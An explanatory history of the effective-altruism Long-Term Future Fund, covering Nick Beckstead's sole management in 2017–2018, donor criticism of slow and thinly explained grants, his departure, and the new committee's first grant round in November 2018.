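# The Long-Term Future Fund's 2018 handover from Nick Beckstead to a grant committee

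## How the fund worked under Nick Beckstead, 2017 to August 2018

The Long-Term Future Fund pools charitable donations and grants them to people and organisations that try to improve humanity's long-term prospects, mainly by reducing the risk of global catastrophes, above all from advanced artificial intelligence. The fund grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement of people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity in the movement, launched the fund in February 2017 and had Nick Beckstead alone choose its grants. He made one grant in March 2017 and a final set in the summer of 2018. CEA passed the fund to a committee of five that October.

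### What CEA offered donors

The fund was one of four on EA Funds, a donation platform that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) built while at Y Combinator, a startup accelerator. CEA first announced the funds on 8 February in *Introducing the EA Funds* (2017). Elie Hassenfeld would run a fund for global health and development, Lewis Bollard one for animal welfare, and Beckstead two: the fund for the long-run future and another for building the EA movement, later known as the EA Community Fund. All three worked for GiveWell, a charity evaluator, or for Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving.

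When the platform opened at the end of the month, Kerry Vaughan (2017), in *EA Funds beta launch*, explained how a donation would become a grant. A donor chose how to split a gift among the four funds, paid once and got one tax receipt. The money then belonged to CEA. The arrangement resembled a donor-advised fund, in which a charity owns the money and someone else advises on its use. The fund manager acted as the adviser and recommended grants, which CEA's trustees had to approve before CEA paid the recipients. Vaughan warned that donors would have to trust CEA to use its discretion in cases it had not planned for, such as a manager resigning or finishing a term with money unspent.

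To give effectively, a donor has to work out which problems matter most, what kind of work would help with them, which charities do that work best, and which of those charities have a funding gap that nobody else will fill. Vaughan argued that donors should focus on the first question, where values differ most, and leave the rest to specialists. Staff at a large foundation work on such questions full time, and they know what the biggest funder in the field plans to do next. Using Open Philanthropy's staff also required little extra time, because they were already studying these charities. CEA did not know how much donors would give, and a manager recruited for the purpose might have felt obliged to spend many hours on a small sum.

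CEA also argued that a donation to the fund would do at least as much good as Open Philanthropy's "last dollar", meaning the least promising grant it still thought worth making. Suppose the fund gives $10,000 to a charity that Open Philanthropy would have supported anyway. Open Philanthropy can then give that charity $10,000 less and spend the difference on its last grant, which the donor has in effect paid for. Vaughan hoped the managers would do better than this minimum. They could back unusual or risky projects that might embarrass Open Philanthropy, move quickly on small requests, and top up organisations where Open Philanthropy limited its own share of the budget.

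Within a few months, CEA conceded that it had understated the risk in this argument, because Open Philanthropy would probably not spend its last dollar for decades. Donors who relied on the argument were therefore trusting Open Philanthropy's judgement over a very long time. CEA did present the whole platform as a three-month trial, and if the trial went well, it wanted no more than half of the managers to be Open Philanthropy staff.

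### The case for Beckstead, and the objection to it

Beckstead trained as a philosopher, took a PhD at Rutgers University and held a research fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. According to his *About Me*, he joined Open Philanthropy in 2014 as an early employee and managed grants and research there, including on machine learning for AI safety. By 2017 he was also the program officer in charge of its grants to the EA movement. He was a trustee of CEA as well, and its trustees had to approve his recommendations. An undated CEA profile, *Nick Beckstead*, also lists him as board chair of CEA US. CEA disclosed in both launch announcements that he was a trustee and that his movement-building fund might give it money.

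For several years before the launch, Beckstead had advised a large private donor through the EA Giving Group, a donor-advised fund. The group was an early backer of Charity Entrepreneurship, Founders Pledge, and two organisations working on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute. Vaughan called this a strong track record but acknowledged that Open Philanthropy's recent arrival in the same areas might make good opportunities harder to find.

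Ben Hoffman (2017) criticised EA Funds in *Effective altruism is self-recommending*. His broader complaint was that EA organisations had come to measure success by the trust and money they attracted and seldom checked whether their earlier predictions had come true. He thought EA Funds would concentrate still more decisions at Open Philanthropy. He described Beckstead as smart and keen to hear arguments against his own views, but objected to how CEA brought donors to him. CEA drew people in with material on global poverty, asked them to trust it as the authority on doing the most good, and then sent their money to one man to give away at his discretion. Hoffman wrote that if CEA wanted people to delegate to Beckstead specifically, it should make a principled case for doing so.

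Vaughan replied that CEA had tried to do that. The fund's page listed the organisations Beckstead had supported and linked to his writings, and the launch post had a section on his track record. Hoffman accepted that both were clear. He still worried that newcomers, who had read so much about experiments and audits, would not expect to end up at a fund of this sort.

CEA had the stronger case on the narrow point, since it had hidden nothing about who would decide. But its evidence was weaker than the phrase "track record" suggests. Beckstead's early backing of certain organisations was some evidence of his judgment and contacts, but not of what those organisations went on to achieve with the money, which was the kind of evidence Hoffman wanted.

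In *EA Community Building*, a talk on his grants at Open Philanthropy, Beckstead (2017) was "very skeptical" of the idea that someone should earn money in order to give and then simply hand it to his two funds. He thought a donor who looked hard for what the big funders had missed was more likely to do something great. He already had plenty of money he could recommend for grants, but he lacked the time to evaluate new things.

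### One grant and a growing balance

The fund made its first grant on 21 March 2017, three weeks after the launch, to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI). Andrew Critch, who had created BERI, had asked Beckstead for $50,000. BERI is a nonprofit that gives administrative, technical and expert support to researchers on existential risk, and because it was independent of any university, it could act faster than a university office. Beckstead explained his reasons in EA Funds' *March 2017* (2017), the payout report, a public page where a manager lists grants and the reasons for them. The idea made sense to him, he knew Critch and believed Critch could carry it out, and he would be able to check in a year or two whether the money had helped. He did not look much into whether someone else would have funded BERI, because he saw himself as a natural first person for a project like this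 to ask.

The fund paid $14,838.02 of the $50,000 because that was all it had. The EA Giving Group and a personal donor-advised fund supplied the other $35,000 or so. The grant went to the kind of new, small recipient that CEA had advertised, but it is hard to know what difference the fund's donors made, because Beckstead might have met the whole request from other sources. He acknowledged that the split raised complicated questions of this kind and said he would discuss them later.

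Beckstead recommended no more grants from the fund until mid-2018, though his other fund gave $83,264 to EA Sweden in January of that year. Bollard had completed four rounds of animal welfare grants by June. Donors and onlookers began to complain about the delay, and the money kept accumulating.

The amount of money in the fund is a little hard to establish. In the spring of 2017, CEA reported that donors had given $118,342 so far and that recurring donations were adding $8,151 a month. At the end of January 2018, Henry Stanley (2018), in *EA Funds hands out money very infrequently*, took a figure of $348,167 from the EA Funds website, which a commenter put at 95% of everything the fund had ever received. Stanley repeated the figure in a second post in April. Evan Gaensbauer (2018), in *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability*, then treated it as the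 April balance, although it dates from January at the latest, and gave it alongside a newer total of more than $1 million.

The newer total was also flawed, because CEA's balances for the end of March 2018 included donations that people had entered on the website but that CEA had not yet received. Some of the large ones, entered during the December giving season, came from people who were trying out the platform and never paid. The animal welfare fund had the biggest discrepancy, with over $500,000 of its March balance still outstanding. CEA removed uncollected money from its published balances that summer. By then, one reader had noticed that Beckstead's final grants totaled about 10 to 15% less than the March figures.

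Most of the growth was still real. The fund eventually paid out about $917,000, roughly $569,000 more than the January figure, and Beckstead mentioned an influx of cryptocurrency donations. CEA held the money as cash.

### The final round

In July 2018 Beckstead recommended grants that used up both of his funds, which left his successors with a small balance. The reports were published on 30 July, with a payout date of 15 August. EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018) gave the same explanation for both funds.

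| Recipient | Long-Term Future Fund | EA Community Fund |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $488,994 | none |
| CFAR | $174,021 | none |
| CEA | $162,537 | $56,061 |
| 80,000 Hours | $91,450 | $75,818 |
| Founders Pledge | none | $393,939 |
| Total | about $917,000 | about $526,000 |

More than half of the fund's money went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the theory of AI alignment, or how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) ran workshops on reasoning, and 80,000 Hours advises people on careers that do good.

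Beckstead suggested that the recipients look for ways to turn money into staff time, such as buying better electronics or subsidising childcare. These organisations were much less short of funds than they used to be, so he thought more money for their ordinary work would add less. He also thought this kind of spending would better reflect what their employees' time was worth and would make the employees happier. Recipients were free to raise salaries instead, or to use the money for something else that seemed better.

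Because the grants were meant to save staff time, Beckstead set the amounts roughly in proportion to each organisation's headcount. He gave MIRI some extra because donors had shown more interest in the Long-Term Future Fund than in the other fund. He left out universities because he thought their regulations made it hard to spend money on saving staff time. He referred readers to what Open Philanthropy had already published for his opinion of each recipient.

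MIRI (2018) supports his first point. MIRI described the grant as mainly for organisational efficiency and staff productivity, and in the same update it announced $1.02 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor and $150,000 from Open Philanthropy for a retraining programme. It did not need the fund's money to keep its researchers employed.

CEA's grant fits the rationale less well. EA Funds reported that CEA would put the $162,537 towards a new project to expand global priorities research in academia, meaning research into which of the world's problems most deserve attention, and especially into questions about the long-term future. The round therefore funded a project to promote academic research, even though it excluded universities and its stated aim was to save staff time. Beckstead was also a trustee of CEA. The launch post had mentioned possible grants to CEA only in connection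 with his movement-building fund, but CEA received nearly three times as much from the Long-Term Future Fund as from that one.

All five recipients in the table were already Open Philanthropy grantees, and Beckstead had named them all in his 2017 talk. The round therefore gave donors roughly the minimum CEA had described at the launch, with little of the hoped-for improvement. One commenter concluded that a gift to either fund was worth about as much as a gift to Open Philanthropy for the same cause. Gaensbauer thought the recipients were the charities donors would have guessed themselves.

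The angriest response came from an anonymous member of the EA community, whose comment Gaensbauer posted on 1 August. The writer wondered whether the explanation, which covered more than $1 million in one paragraph and a few bullet points, was "a joke or a calculated insult", and thought that someone with a passing knowledge of well-known EA organisations could have produced it in three minutes. The writer took the talk of electronics and childcare as a sign that the field had no more use for money. Gaensbauer defended spending on staff, who often give up better-paid work, but he thought it a separate question whether new projects could have used the money better.

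The complaint about length has some merit. For a $14,838 grant to BERI, Beckstead had explained what the organisation did, why he trusted its founder and how he would judge the result. For a sum about sixty times larger, he gave one general reason and referred readers to Open Philanthropy's write-ups for the rest. Those write-ups show that the recipients had been examined. But they explained why Open Philanthropy had given its own money to these organisations, and the fund's donors could fairly ask why their money should go there too.

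Another commenter objected to the exclusion of universities and suspected that the EA community was prejudiced against academic research. The commenter wanted the fund to compare projects by their methods and prospects, regardless of who employed the researchers. The head of operations at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which studies the same questions that CEA's new project was to promote, replied that Beckstead's reason for the exclusion was sound in Oxford's case. The institute could not pay directly for its employees' childcare or raise their salaries to cover it, because the university has a standard pay scale. The head of operations added that Open Philanthropy was the institute's largest donor and that Beckstead had been the officer behind that grant, which is evidence against the charge of prejudice. The critic replied that a grant could also save a researcher's time by paying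 someone else to take over teaching or by buying better equipment. The pay scale doesn't prevent either, and equipment had been one of Beckstead's own examples.

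## Why the fund changed hands

Months before donors saw the July grants, Beckstead had told CEA that he was interested in giving up the fund. People had been complaining about EA Funds for even longer. In September 2017, a member of an EA Facebook group asked why the funds were doing so little, and the criticism grew more detailed over the following year.

### The complaints of early 2018

In his January post, *EA Funds hands out money very infrequently*, Henry Stanley wrote that he had asked CEA about the slow pace of grants. CEA replied that managers had wide discretion over timing and tended to pay out large sums at long intervals, and that it might reconsider this. Stanley thought it was a problem that the four funds held about $1.1 million in total without committing to a date for paying it out. He pointed out that he could put his monthly donations in a low-risk investment and give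 the total to a global development charity at the end of the year. He was less concerned about the animal welfare fund, because Bollard made many small grants that Stanley doubted he could match.

Hassenfeld answered in the comments that he expected to pay out whenever GiveWell allocated its own discretionary money, normally four times a year. Beckstead did not reply. One reader suggested that several people should share responsibility for each fund, to check controversial decisions and speed up the work. Gaensbauer argued that the managers' main jobs would usually come first and that CEA should appoint more managers. The remedy CEA chose in October had therefore already been suggested in January.

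In a second post, on 4 April, Stanley estimated the cost of the delay. EA organisations surveyed at the end of 2017 discounted future donations by an average of 12% a year, so $100 arriving in a year was worth about $88 to them now. By that measure, holding the Long-Term Future Fund's $348,167 for a year would cost about $42,000. Stanley also objected that the money sat in cash when US Treasury bonds would have paid 1 to 2%, or roughly $3,500 to $7,000 a year. Without a schedule, donors could not judge whether to give to the fund or directly to a charity. The longer a fund held their money, the further its priorities might drift from what they had meant to support.

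He proposed that the funds pay out about every three months and keep any remainder in low-risk investments. If a manager was too busy, the fund could send money regularly to the leading charities in its area until the manager found something better.

The argument about cost depends mostly on the 12% figure, which Stanley found surprisingly high given how much money Open Philanthropy had available. The figure was also an average, and a new project that cannot start without the money loses far more by waiting a year than an organisation with healthy reserves, which loses little. The complaint about the missing schedule holds at any discount rate, since donors can't calculate the cost of delay without knowing when a fund will spend.

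The CEA employee responsible for EA Funds replied that many of Stanley's points seemed valid and that he expected to publish more detail within a couple of weeks. CEA published nothing further until August. It later listed the delay on its *Mistakes we've made* page and noted there that the August post followed another public complaint.

### Beckstead's April update

Beckstead posted his own update in April, saying he was writing because the balances had grown and people had expressed concern about the lack of grants and news. He was a few months behind a schedule he had never made public. He now planned to recommend grants that would use up all the money by 1 July at the latest, and he expected to choose organisations he knew and had supported before. After that he expected to make grants about once a year, each time either spending most of the money or explaining why he was holding it.

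He also said that he was not reviewing unsolicited proposals for small new projects, such as one or two people working for a year or two. He lacked the time to vet them properly, so he rarely gave one much thought unless someone he trusted strongly recommended it. He worried less about wasting money than about the harm a poorly vetted project might do. For example, it might represent important ideas badly and put people off them, or it might fail but carry on too long, keeping a better project from taking its place.

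These are reasons to vet new projects carefully, but they don't settle who should do the vetting. Beckstead's answer was EA Grants, a separate CEA programme for individuals and small projects, where he said there would be more time for vetting. But EA Grants was not open to public applications. A commenter on Stanley's April post knew of one applicant for whom the opening date had been pushed back by a month every month since November 2017. At the start of August, CEA (2018) was still accepting candidates by referral only, because nobody was working on the programme full time. CEA later admitted that it had promised several times in 2018 to open a round and had not done so, which gave people a mistaken idea of whether the community needed other sources of funding.

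A newcomer without connections could therefore get little attention from the fund, and the programme Beckstead recommended instead had no open application. The same commenter saw this as the main weakness in EA funding. Funding an early project usually means backing a person, which requires either existing trust or a lot of staff time, and all three funders (Open Philanthropy, EA Funds and EA Grants) were short of staff.

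### Gaensbauer's post and Beckstead's replies

Gaensbauer's post of 22 July accused CEA of giving donors the wrong idea of what their money would fund. On the fund's page, CEA had suggested that people who preferred established organisations might not want to donate, because the manager had a record of funding newer ones and was likely to continue. The April update suggested otherwise. Gaensbauer thought many donors would otherwise have given to new projects directly, so the fund might have drawn money away from the work they hoped it would support.

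He also thought Beckstead was giving the fund too little attention. Hassenfeld and Bollard also had demanding jobs elsewhere, but Hassenfeld had paid out $1.5 million in April, Bollard had paid out about $750,000 over March and April, and both had answered donors' questions in public. Gaensbauer asked for a new plan and more managers, and he urged people to stop giving to Beckstead's two funds until something changed. One reader, who had donated to the Long-Term Future Fund every month for over a year, said they would cancel.

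Beckstead replied within days that he had made few grants mainly because he could make most of the ones he wanted through Open Philanthropy, where he had more money. He agreed that a manager with more time would probably be better, if CEA could find someone suitable.

In a second reply, Beckstead addressed the charge that the fund had changed its purpose. When it began, he had not decided how to split the money between new and established organisations. He had since moved towards established ones because EA Grants had started up and he had found fewer new organisations that he wanted to prioritise. Open Philanthropy's spending on established organisations had also grown faster than he expected, which was a reason to give elsewhere, but on balance he still favoured established organisations.

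Beckstead regretted the wording on the fund's page. He had wanted to warn donors that he might back new organisations and that doing so carried risks, and he thought "may" would have been more accurate than "likely". He thought the rest of the page described a fund that he would give away at his discretion to organisations working on EA and global catastrophic risks.

That is a fair reading of the page, but donors also had grounds for theirs. At the launch, Vaughan had raised the prospect of unusual and risky grants, and CEA later wrote that considering small, new projects was "originally one of the functions we hoped EA Funds would provide". CEA had led donors to expect grants that the fund's manager did not think he had agreed to make, and for more than a year it did not correct him or the donors.

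Gaensbauer came to much the same view. He wrote that Beckstead's explanation more than cleared him of bad faith, and he apologised for the accusations his post had attracted. He now blamed CEA for not telling donors how the fund was really run. He still thought the fund should support new projects, but he accepted that Beckstead's time was better spent on established organisations, which he saw as a reason to find other managers.

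### Beckstead's reasons for leaving

CEA announced in August that Beckstead would step down from both funds. It published his explanation in *EA Funds* (2018), an update on the whole platform. He wrote that the original plan was for him to use the funds for grants he wanted to make but could not make through Open Philanthropy, and that this was not supposed to take much extra time.

Beckstead found fewer such grants than he had expected, partly because Open Philanthropy's budget in these areas grew so quickly. He mostly could not make his existing grants at Open Philanthropy larger, which was a large part of why he chose the recipients he did in the fund's final round.

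Beckstead could have spent more time looking for other grant opportunities, but working on Open Philanthropy's grants generally seemed more valuable, especially as EA Grants and BERI were moving into the area with smaller budgets and more time. He concluded that the funds should be managed by people who could not make most of their grants by other means, and for whom it would make sense to give the funds more attention. New managers would also bring different perspectives and could build their own track records.

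The argument explains why Beckstead's funds stalled while Bollard's did not, although both men worked at Open Philanthropy. One commenter guessed that Bollard often had grants left over that Open Philanthropy would not fund, whereas Beckstead could usually persuade it to fund his. Another found in its grants database that, since the launch of EA Funds, Beckstead had investigated grants of $2.7 million to CEA and $3.75 million to MIRI, which together were much larger than the fund.

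Beckstead's claim that there were few opportunities is less secure. He had encountered few grants that Open Philanthropy could not make, but he was also turning away most unsolicited proposals for small projects, where many such grants would have been found. The shortage may have been partly a result of how little time he had to look. Either way, the fund needed a different manager, because someone with a much larger budget elsewhere will nearly always have something better to do. CEA had presented the small demand on Beckstead's time as an advantage in 2017, but it became the main reason for replacing him.

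CEA also wrote that early in 2018, with the platform running stably, it had moved staff to other projects and set aside some work on EA Funds, including technical improvements and regular check-ins with the managers. At a staff retreat in mid-June, it decided to return to that work. CEA said it had known about the problems before critics raised them again, and it regretted waiting for good news before saying anything.

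CEA had also lost some confidence in the argument it had made at launch. It had hoped the managers would find good grants that their employers passed over, but they had not always done so. It now worried that drawing every manager from GiveWell and Open Philanthropy narrowed the range of views behind funding decisions. It told donors who knew the community well that they might do better by choosing where to give themselves, for example by backing an early project they had heard of through friends.

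### Whether criticism caused the change

The order of events rules out the simplest story, in which Gaensbauer's post drove Beckstead out.

| Date | Public criticism | Beckstead and CEA |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2018 | Stanley's first post (31 January) | CEA puts work on EA Funds aside |
| April | Stanley's second post (4 April) | Beckstead posts his update and tells CEA he is interested in leaving |
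| Late May | | The search for successors begins |
| Mid-June | | CEA decides to resume work on the platform |
| July | Gaensbauer's post (22 July) | Beckstead's final grants |
| August | | CEA announces his departure |
| 27 October | | CEA names the new teams |

Beckstead's replies to Gaensbauer are hard to reconcile with this chronology. In late July he said that appointing a new manager was under consideration and that, for now, he had no plans to change how he made grants. Perhaps he regarded his departure as conditional on CEA finding successors. Still, the thread gave readers no indication that the search had already been under way for two months.

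The earlier complaints are more likely to have influenced the handover. Beckstead wrote his April update partly in response to them, and he raised the question of leaving while he was drafting it. But his stated reasons would have applied even if no donor had complained. He came closest to mentioning the criticism when he said that new managers would be more satisfying to the community.

Criticism had a clearer effect on the fund's grant schedule. In August CEA still opposed a fixed schedule, arguing that a good grant made later is likely to be better than a rushed one. By October it had committed most of the funds, including this one, to paying out three times a year, much as Stanley had asked. When a reader complained that the October announcement gave the community no credit for foreseeing these problems, CEA acknowledged that the changes were "to a large degree inspired by feedback from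 donors and the community". CEA was describing all the changes, including the schedule and a new team for the animal welfare fund, so its statement is only weak evidence about why Beckstead left. The most likely explanation is that he wanted to leave because the fund duplicated his job, that the complaints of early 2018 helped prompt a decision, and that Gaensbauer's post added to the pressure on CEA to explain itself.

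### The case for teams

In October CEA gave four reasons for replacing single managers with teams. More people would put more total effort into finding, vetting and choosing grants, which should improve the grants' quality and range. They would also have more capacity to write detailed explanations, which donors had found lacking in July. A team would bring more perspectives and more personal contacts, so it could hear about projects that one manager would never come across. Finally, more people would gain experience of making grants, a skill that few in the community had.

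Beckstead instead argued for managers who did not have another large budget to spend. One such person would have met that condition, but a team of five Open Philanthropy officers would not have. CEA's first reason also depends on the members having time for the fund, since several busy people can neglect it as easily as one.

CEA called the new arrangement a pilot and kept Hassenfeld as sole manager of the global development fund, as "something of a control group". The comparison could not show much, because his fund worked in another field and he expected mostly to follow GiveWell's allocations. That December, a reviewer of AI safety charities was sceptical of the change. The reviewer reasoned that Beckstead must have come across plenty of possible grants in his work, and would have made them if the fund really had a lower bar than Open Philanthropy. The reviewer allowed that more managers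 might find more uncontroversial ideas to fund. Someone replied that, as far as they knew, the new managers had no other large sums of discretionary money, so they would have more reason than Beckstead to use this fund.

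## How the committee worked and its first round, November 2018

CEA named Beckstead's five successors in October 2018, after searching for about five months. In August it had said it wanted people who were widely respected in the community, had some experience of funding relevant organisations at moderate scale, and had enough time to make grants about twice a year or more.

### The members and the rules

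Matt Fallshaw, the chair, co-founded Bellroy, which makes wallets and bags, and founded a software company, Trike Apps. He had also helped develop and host the original websites for the EA Forum and LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, and had supported CEA, CFAR and MIRI as they grew. In 2018, according to CEA, he split his time between MIRI in Berkeley and his home in Melbourne.

Oliver Habryka led LessWrong. He had earlier been strategic director of CEA's American branch and had run the EA Global conferences of 2015 and 2016 (Jonas Vollmer and Sam Deere, *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers*, 2021). Matt Wage had long been earning to give, which means taking well-paid work in order to donate from it. He joined the EA Meta Fund's new committee at the same time. The other members were Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy, and Alex Zhu. Beckstead stayed on as an adviser, as did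 Vollmer, who was then at the EA Foundation, another charity in the movement.

The new committee ended the fund's reliance on an Open Philanthropy employee, but it still had close ties to the organisations that received the July grants. Fallshaw was connected to three of the four, and Habryka had worked for CEA and taught at CFAR.

CEA thought that disagreement over grants, or poor group dynamics, was plausibly the largest risk of replacing a single manager with a committee. It let each team devise its own procedure and planned to compare the procedures after the June 2019 round. The Long-Term Future Fund's team was considering approval voting, in which each voter supports as many options as they like and the options with the most support win.

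Under approval voting, each member would mark every application that he or she would fund. If members could name only one favourite each, five good applications might get one vote apiece, and nobody would learn which of them had broad support. Approval voting avoids that problem but doesn't record how strongly members feel. An application that all five members find acceptable beats one that two members think outstanding and the other three do not understand, which is a drawback for a fund that hopes to find unusual projects. The members later used a spreadsheet in which each of them entered a vote and a suggested amount for every application, and the amounts gave some indication of how strongly they felt.

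During the pilot, the committee would make grants every November, February and June. CEA would review that schedule after the summer of 2019, though it expected to keep at least two rounds a year. If the pilot succeeded, Hassenfeld would consider forming his own team from mid-2019. The fixed dates left the committee about a month to find, assess and choose its first recipients. CEA had warned against this kind of haste in August.

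### The first five grants

The committee wanted to finish before the December giving season, so it ran a very short application process, which still drew more than 50 submissions from small projects. It granted $95,500 of the about $120,000 it had. The members left the rest unspent because they had no time to evaluate many applications that looked promising, and they said they might ask some of those applicants to apply again.

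| Recipient | Purpose | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Kulveit | Summer school on AI safety | $21,000 |
| Ozzie Gooen | Online forecasting community | $20,000 |
| Orpheus Lummis and Vaughn DiMarco | AI Safety Unconference | about $4,500 |
| MIRI | Research on AI alignment | $40,000 |
| Ought | Applying alignment ideas in practice | $10,000 |
| Total | | $95,500 |

New and small projects, the top three in the table, received $45,500, or 48% of the money. Beckstead's July round had given them nothing.

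The committee wrote a paragraph explaining each choice in the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018). Kulveit's summer school, then going into its second year, introduced potential researchers to technical problems in AI safety. Public materials, and what some members knew privately about the participants, suggested that the first year had gone well. Members thought such a school was valuable if the content, participants and logistics were all good, and they funded Kulveit's request in full.

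Gooen wanted to build a community that would forecast quantities of interest to EA organisations, such as how many people would change their career plans in 2020 because of 80,000 Hours. The organisations could then use the forecasts to set priorities. He had built Guesstimate, a tool for calculating with uncertain numbers, and some committee members had discussed the new project with him in detail. The grant covered basic setup and initial testing.

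An unconference is a meeting whose participants set the programme. Lummis and DiMarco planned theirs for the last day of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, so that AI researchers with and without a background in safety could meet. The committee based its decision on its members' dealings with some of the organisers and on the quality of the organisations taking part. The organisers had not yet decided whether to hold the event, so the committee made the grant conditional on it taking place.

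In all three decisions, the members relied partly on their personal knowledge of the people involved. Beckstead had likewise backed BERI because he knew Andrew Critch. Five managers knew more people than one did, but applicants whom none of them knew were still at a disadvantage. When EA Funds surveyed donors in 2020, some asked how the fund handled conflicts of interest. The Long-Term Future Fund reported that EA Funds was preparing a policy with stricter rules on grants to managers' personal acquaintances.

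The committee explained its largest grant, to MIRI, in the least detail. It wrote that MIRI's new research directions were one promising approach to alignment and that MIRI believed it could use more money productively. Nearly every charity believes that about itself, and MIRI had received far more from the fund a few months before. The committee's chair, Fallshaw, also spent part of his working time at MIRI. CEA had disclosed this in October, but the committee did not mention it in the November report or say whether Fallshaw had taken part in the decision.

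The committee was more candid about its reasons for funding Ought, a nonprofit that was trying to apply ideas from alignment research in the real world. Members liked its approach and team but understood that it had more trouble hiring than raising money. They kept the grant small and intended it partly to signal to others what kind of organisation they were likely to fund. Ought and Gooen both received further grants in the next round.

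### How members judged applications

The Long-Term Future Fund held a public question session on the EA Forum on 20 December, three weeks after the grants (Long-Term Future Fund 2018). When someone asked what criteria the members used, Habryka replied that he did not expect to score applications on a rubric, any more than an investor in startups would. Competence, track record, a clear purpose and neglect by other funders all mattered to him. But he mostly expected to rely on his own understanding of what was important in the world and on whether he thought the applicant's plan would work, an approach he called "model-driven granting".

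This meant he would turn down capable people who were working from assumptions he did not share or on problems he thought unimportant. He would also have to spend a lot of time understanding what each applicant was trying to do.

He allowed for two exceptions. Some people with a record of valuable work mainly need more slack, and for them he would ask how much the slack would improve their output. He was also open to rewarding finished work, since it is much easier to tell whether a project did good after it is over, and such rewards give others a reason to do good work.

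Habryka acknowledged that his approach made it harder for applicants to guess whether he would recommend them, but he expected fewer people to shape their proposals around a scoring system or prestige. He also thought this approach was the only way he would learn which projects work, because he could compare his specific predictions with what happened.

The advantage over a rubric is real, because applicants can tailor their applications to a published scoring system. The claim about learning depends on members writing down their predictions, and the committee published none with its November grants. Without published predictions, a donor could not tell whether a disappointing project had surprised the committee or was a risk it had knowingly taken. Hoffman had made a similar complaint about EA organisations in 2017.

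Habryka spoke only for himself. One colleague called his answer broadly representative of their own thinking, and another member expected each manager to have a different answer. Members differed over how to divide the money. Habryka thought small projects were short of funding, was more excited by the grants to them, and expected an even split between small projects and larger organisations. Another member expected 50 to 70% to go to larger organisations. That member thought a small project had to beat the best existing organisations, but accepted that a small sum could do more good in a new project than in a large budget. In November, 48% of the money went to small projects, which was compatible with both forecasts.

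The members planned to keep taking applications, and Habryka expected much of their work to be encouraging people to start or expand projects. Like Beckstead in April, he told people whose plans also suited EA Grants to apply there first. One reason was that the fund could not make grants below $10,000, although it had just awarded the unconference about $4,500.

Members also described what other money they controlled, which mattered because Beckstead had wanted successors without another large budget. Wage and Fallshaw gave away their own earnings. One member knew other funders who would take that member's recommendations seriously, and another personally funded projects that were too small and "much too weird" for anyone else. Habryka had LessWrong's budget, which he expected to overlap very little with the fund. Nobody described a budget like Open Philanthropy's, so the committee met Beckstead's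 condition.

### Expertise and time

After the October announcement, a commenter called Dunja asked which of the managers were research experts, what record showed this, and which outside experts they would consult if none of them were. Fallshaw answered that he was not sure what would count as a qualification, but cited his more than ten years of following the field and his role as an adviser to MIRI. At the December session, someone asked why anyone should expect the team to run the fund as well as a person with a doctorate in AI, biosecurity or nuclear security.

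The objection has less force for a summer school or an unconference, where a funder mostly has to judge the organisers. It matters more for the $50,000 that went to MIRI and Ought. Some AI safety organisations, including MIRI, kept part of their research private because they thought publishing it could be dangerous. Committee members said they would not normally see this research. They judged organisations by their past research and their staff, and might also consider the general direction of the private research. If a decision depended on the details, they would ask the organisation to share them. When the committee did not see an organisation's plans, it could not do much of what Habryka had described, because that required working out whether the plans would succeed.

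When the fund recruited new managers in 2020, it looked for people with strong backgrounds in AI safety and strategy research so that it could assess such grants more carefully.

The committee was also short of time. Habryka had spent about 12 hours investigating applications for the November round and about two hours a week on the fund since then. He expected to settle at three or four hours a week, rising to about 15 in busy weeks around four times a year, and he thought the other members would do less. If all five had matched his 12 hours, the committee would have spent 60 hours on more than 50 applications, or little more than an hour each. Another member said the team had felt the time pressure keenly and would have liked more time to investigate several applicants.

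A latecomer to the session estimated that this volunteer labour would be worth $225,000 a year, perhaps a quarter of what the fund gave away, if five managers each gave 150 hours a year and their time was valued at $300 an hour. They asked who was paying for it, and whether unpaid managers were sure that volunteering was better than earning the money and donating it.

At $300 an hour, 60 hours of work comes to $18,000, or nearly a fifth of the $95,500 granted in November. This probably overstates the cost, because it takes Habryka's hours as typical. He also doubted that the work was much of a sacrifice. He considered at least 20% of his time dull logistics, but thought he would have wanted to have most of the conversations about long-term strategy anyway. The comparison is still useful for judging whether a committee was worthwhile. The hours would be easier to justify if the committee had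 more money to distribute. One member made the related argument that pooling many people's donations justifies more research than any of them could justify alone.

### How much the fund could give away

The committee estimated that it would have been interested in giving about $250,000 to the small projects that applied in November. That was more than twice what it had, so it could not have funded all of them even with unlimited time.

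The committee used this figure to estimate how much it could usefully spend in a year. It expected a similar set of applications every three months and put the total for small projects at about $800,000 a year. Four rounds at $250,000 would come to $1 million and three to $750,000, so $800,000 is a rounded guess between the two. The committee then assumed that small projects should get 40% of the money and established organisations 60%, which puts the total at $2 million.

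The other $1.2 million comes entirely from the assumed ratio. The committee had not added up what established organisations needed, though it said the estimate depended on those needs. With Habryka's even split, the same $800,000 gives a total of $1.6 million. If small projects got only 30%, the total would be about $2.7 million. The figure for small projects is more informative because it is at least based on applications that members had seen.

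Kulveit, who had just received $21,000, discussed that part of the estimate on the EA Forum, where the Long-Term Future Fund had reposted its report. He put the funding gap for small and new long-term projects at more than $1 million, counting only those he was confident would do good. He thought two slogans had misled people: that the field was short of talent rather than money, and that Open Philanthropy had solved the funding problem.

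He suggested sorting projects by size and by how established or risky they were. Large, proven organisations had plenty of money and were limited mainly by hiring and by how fast they could grow without damage. Small, unproven projects probably did lack money, as well as advisers and people who could vouch for them, so plentiful funding for large organisations didn't mean that small projects were well funded.

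Kulveit had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but he also knew the small projects at first hand, and the committee's own observations support him. It had seen far more small projects worth funding than it could pay for, and it had kept Ought's grant small because Ought's main difficulty was hiring. A committee member basically agreed with him, but thought that with its existing structure and fairly simple way of collecting applications, the fund could comfortably give small projects about $1 million. Beyond that, the member preferred that other funders join in or the fund reorganise.

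Donations were well short of either figure. According to the questioner who had estimated the cost of the managers' time, the fund's grants and remaining balance came to about $1.18 million. That averages roughly $640,000 a year over the 22 months since the launch, about a third of what the committee thought it could spend.

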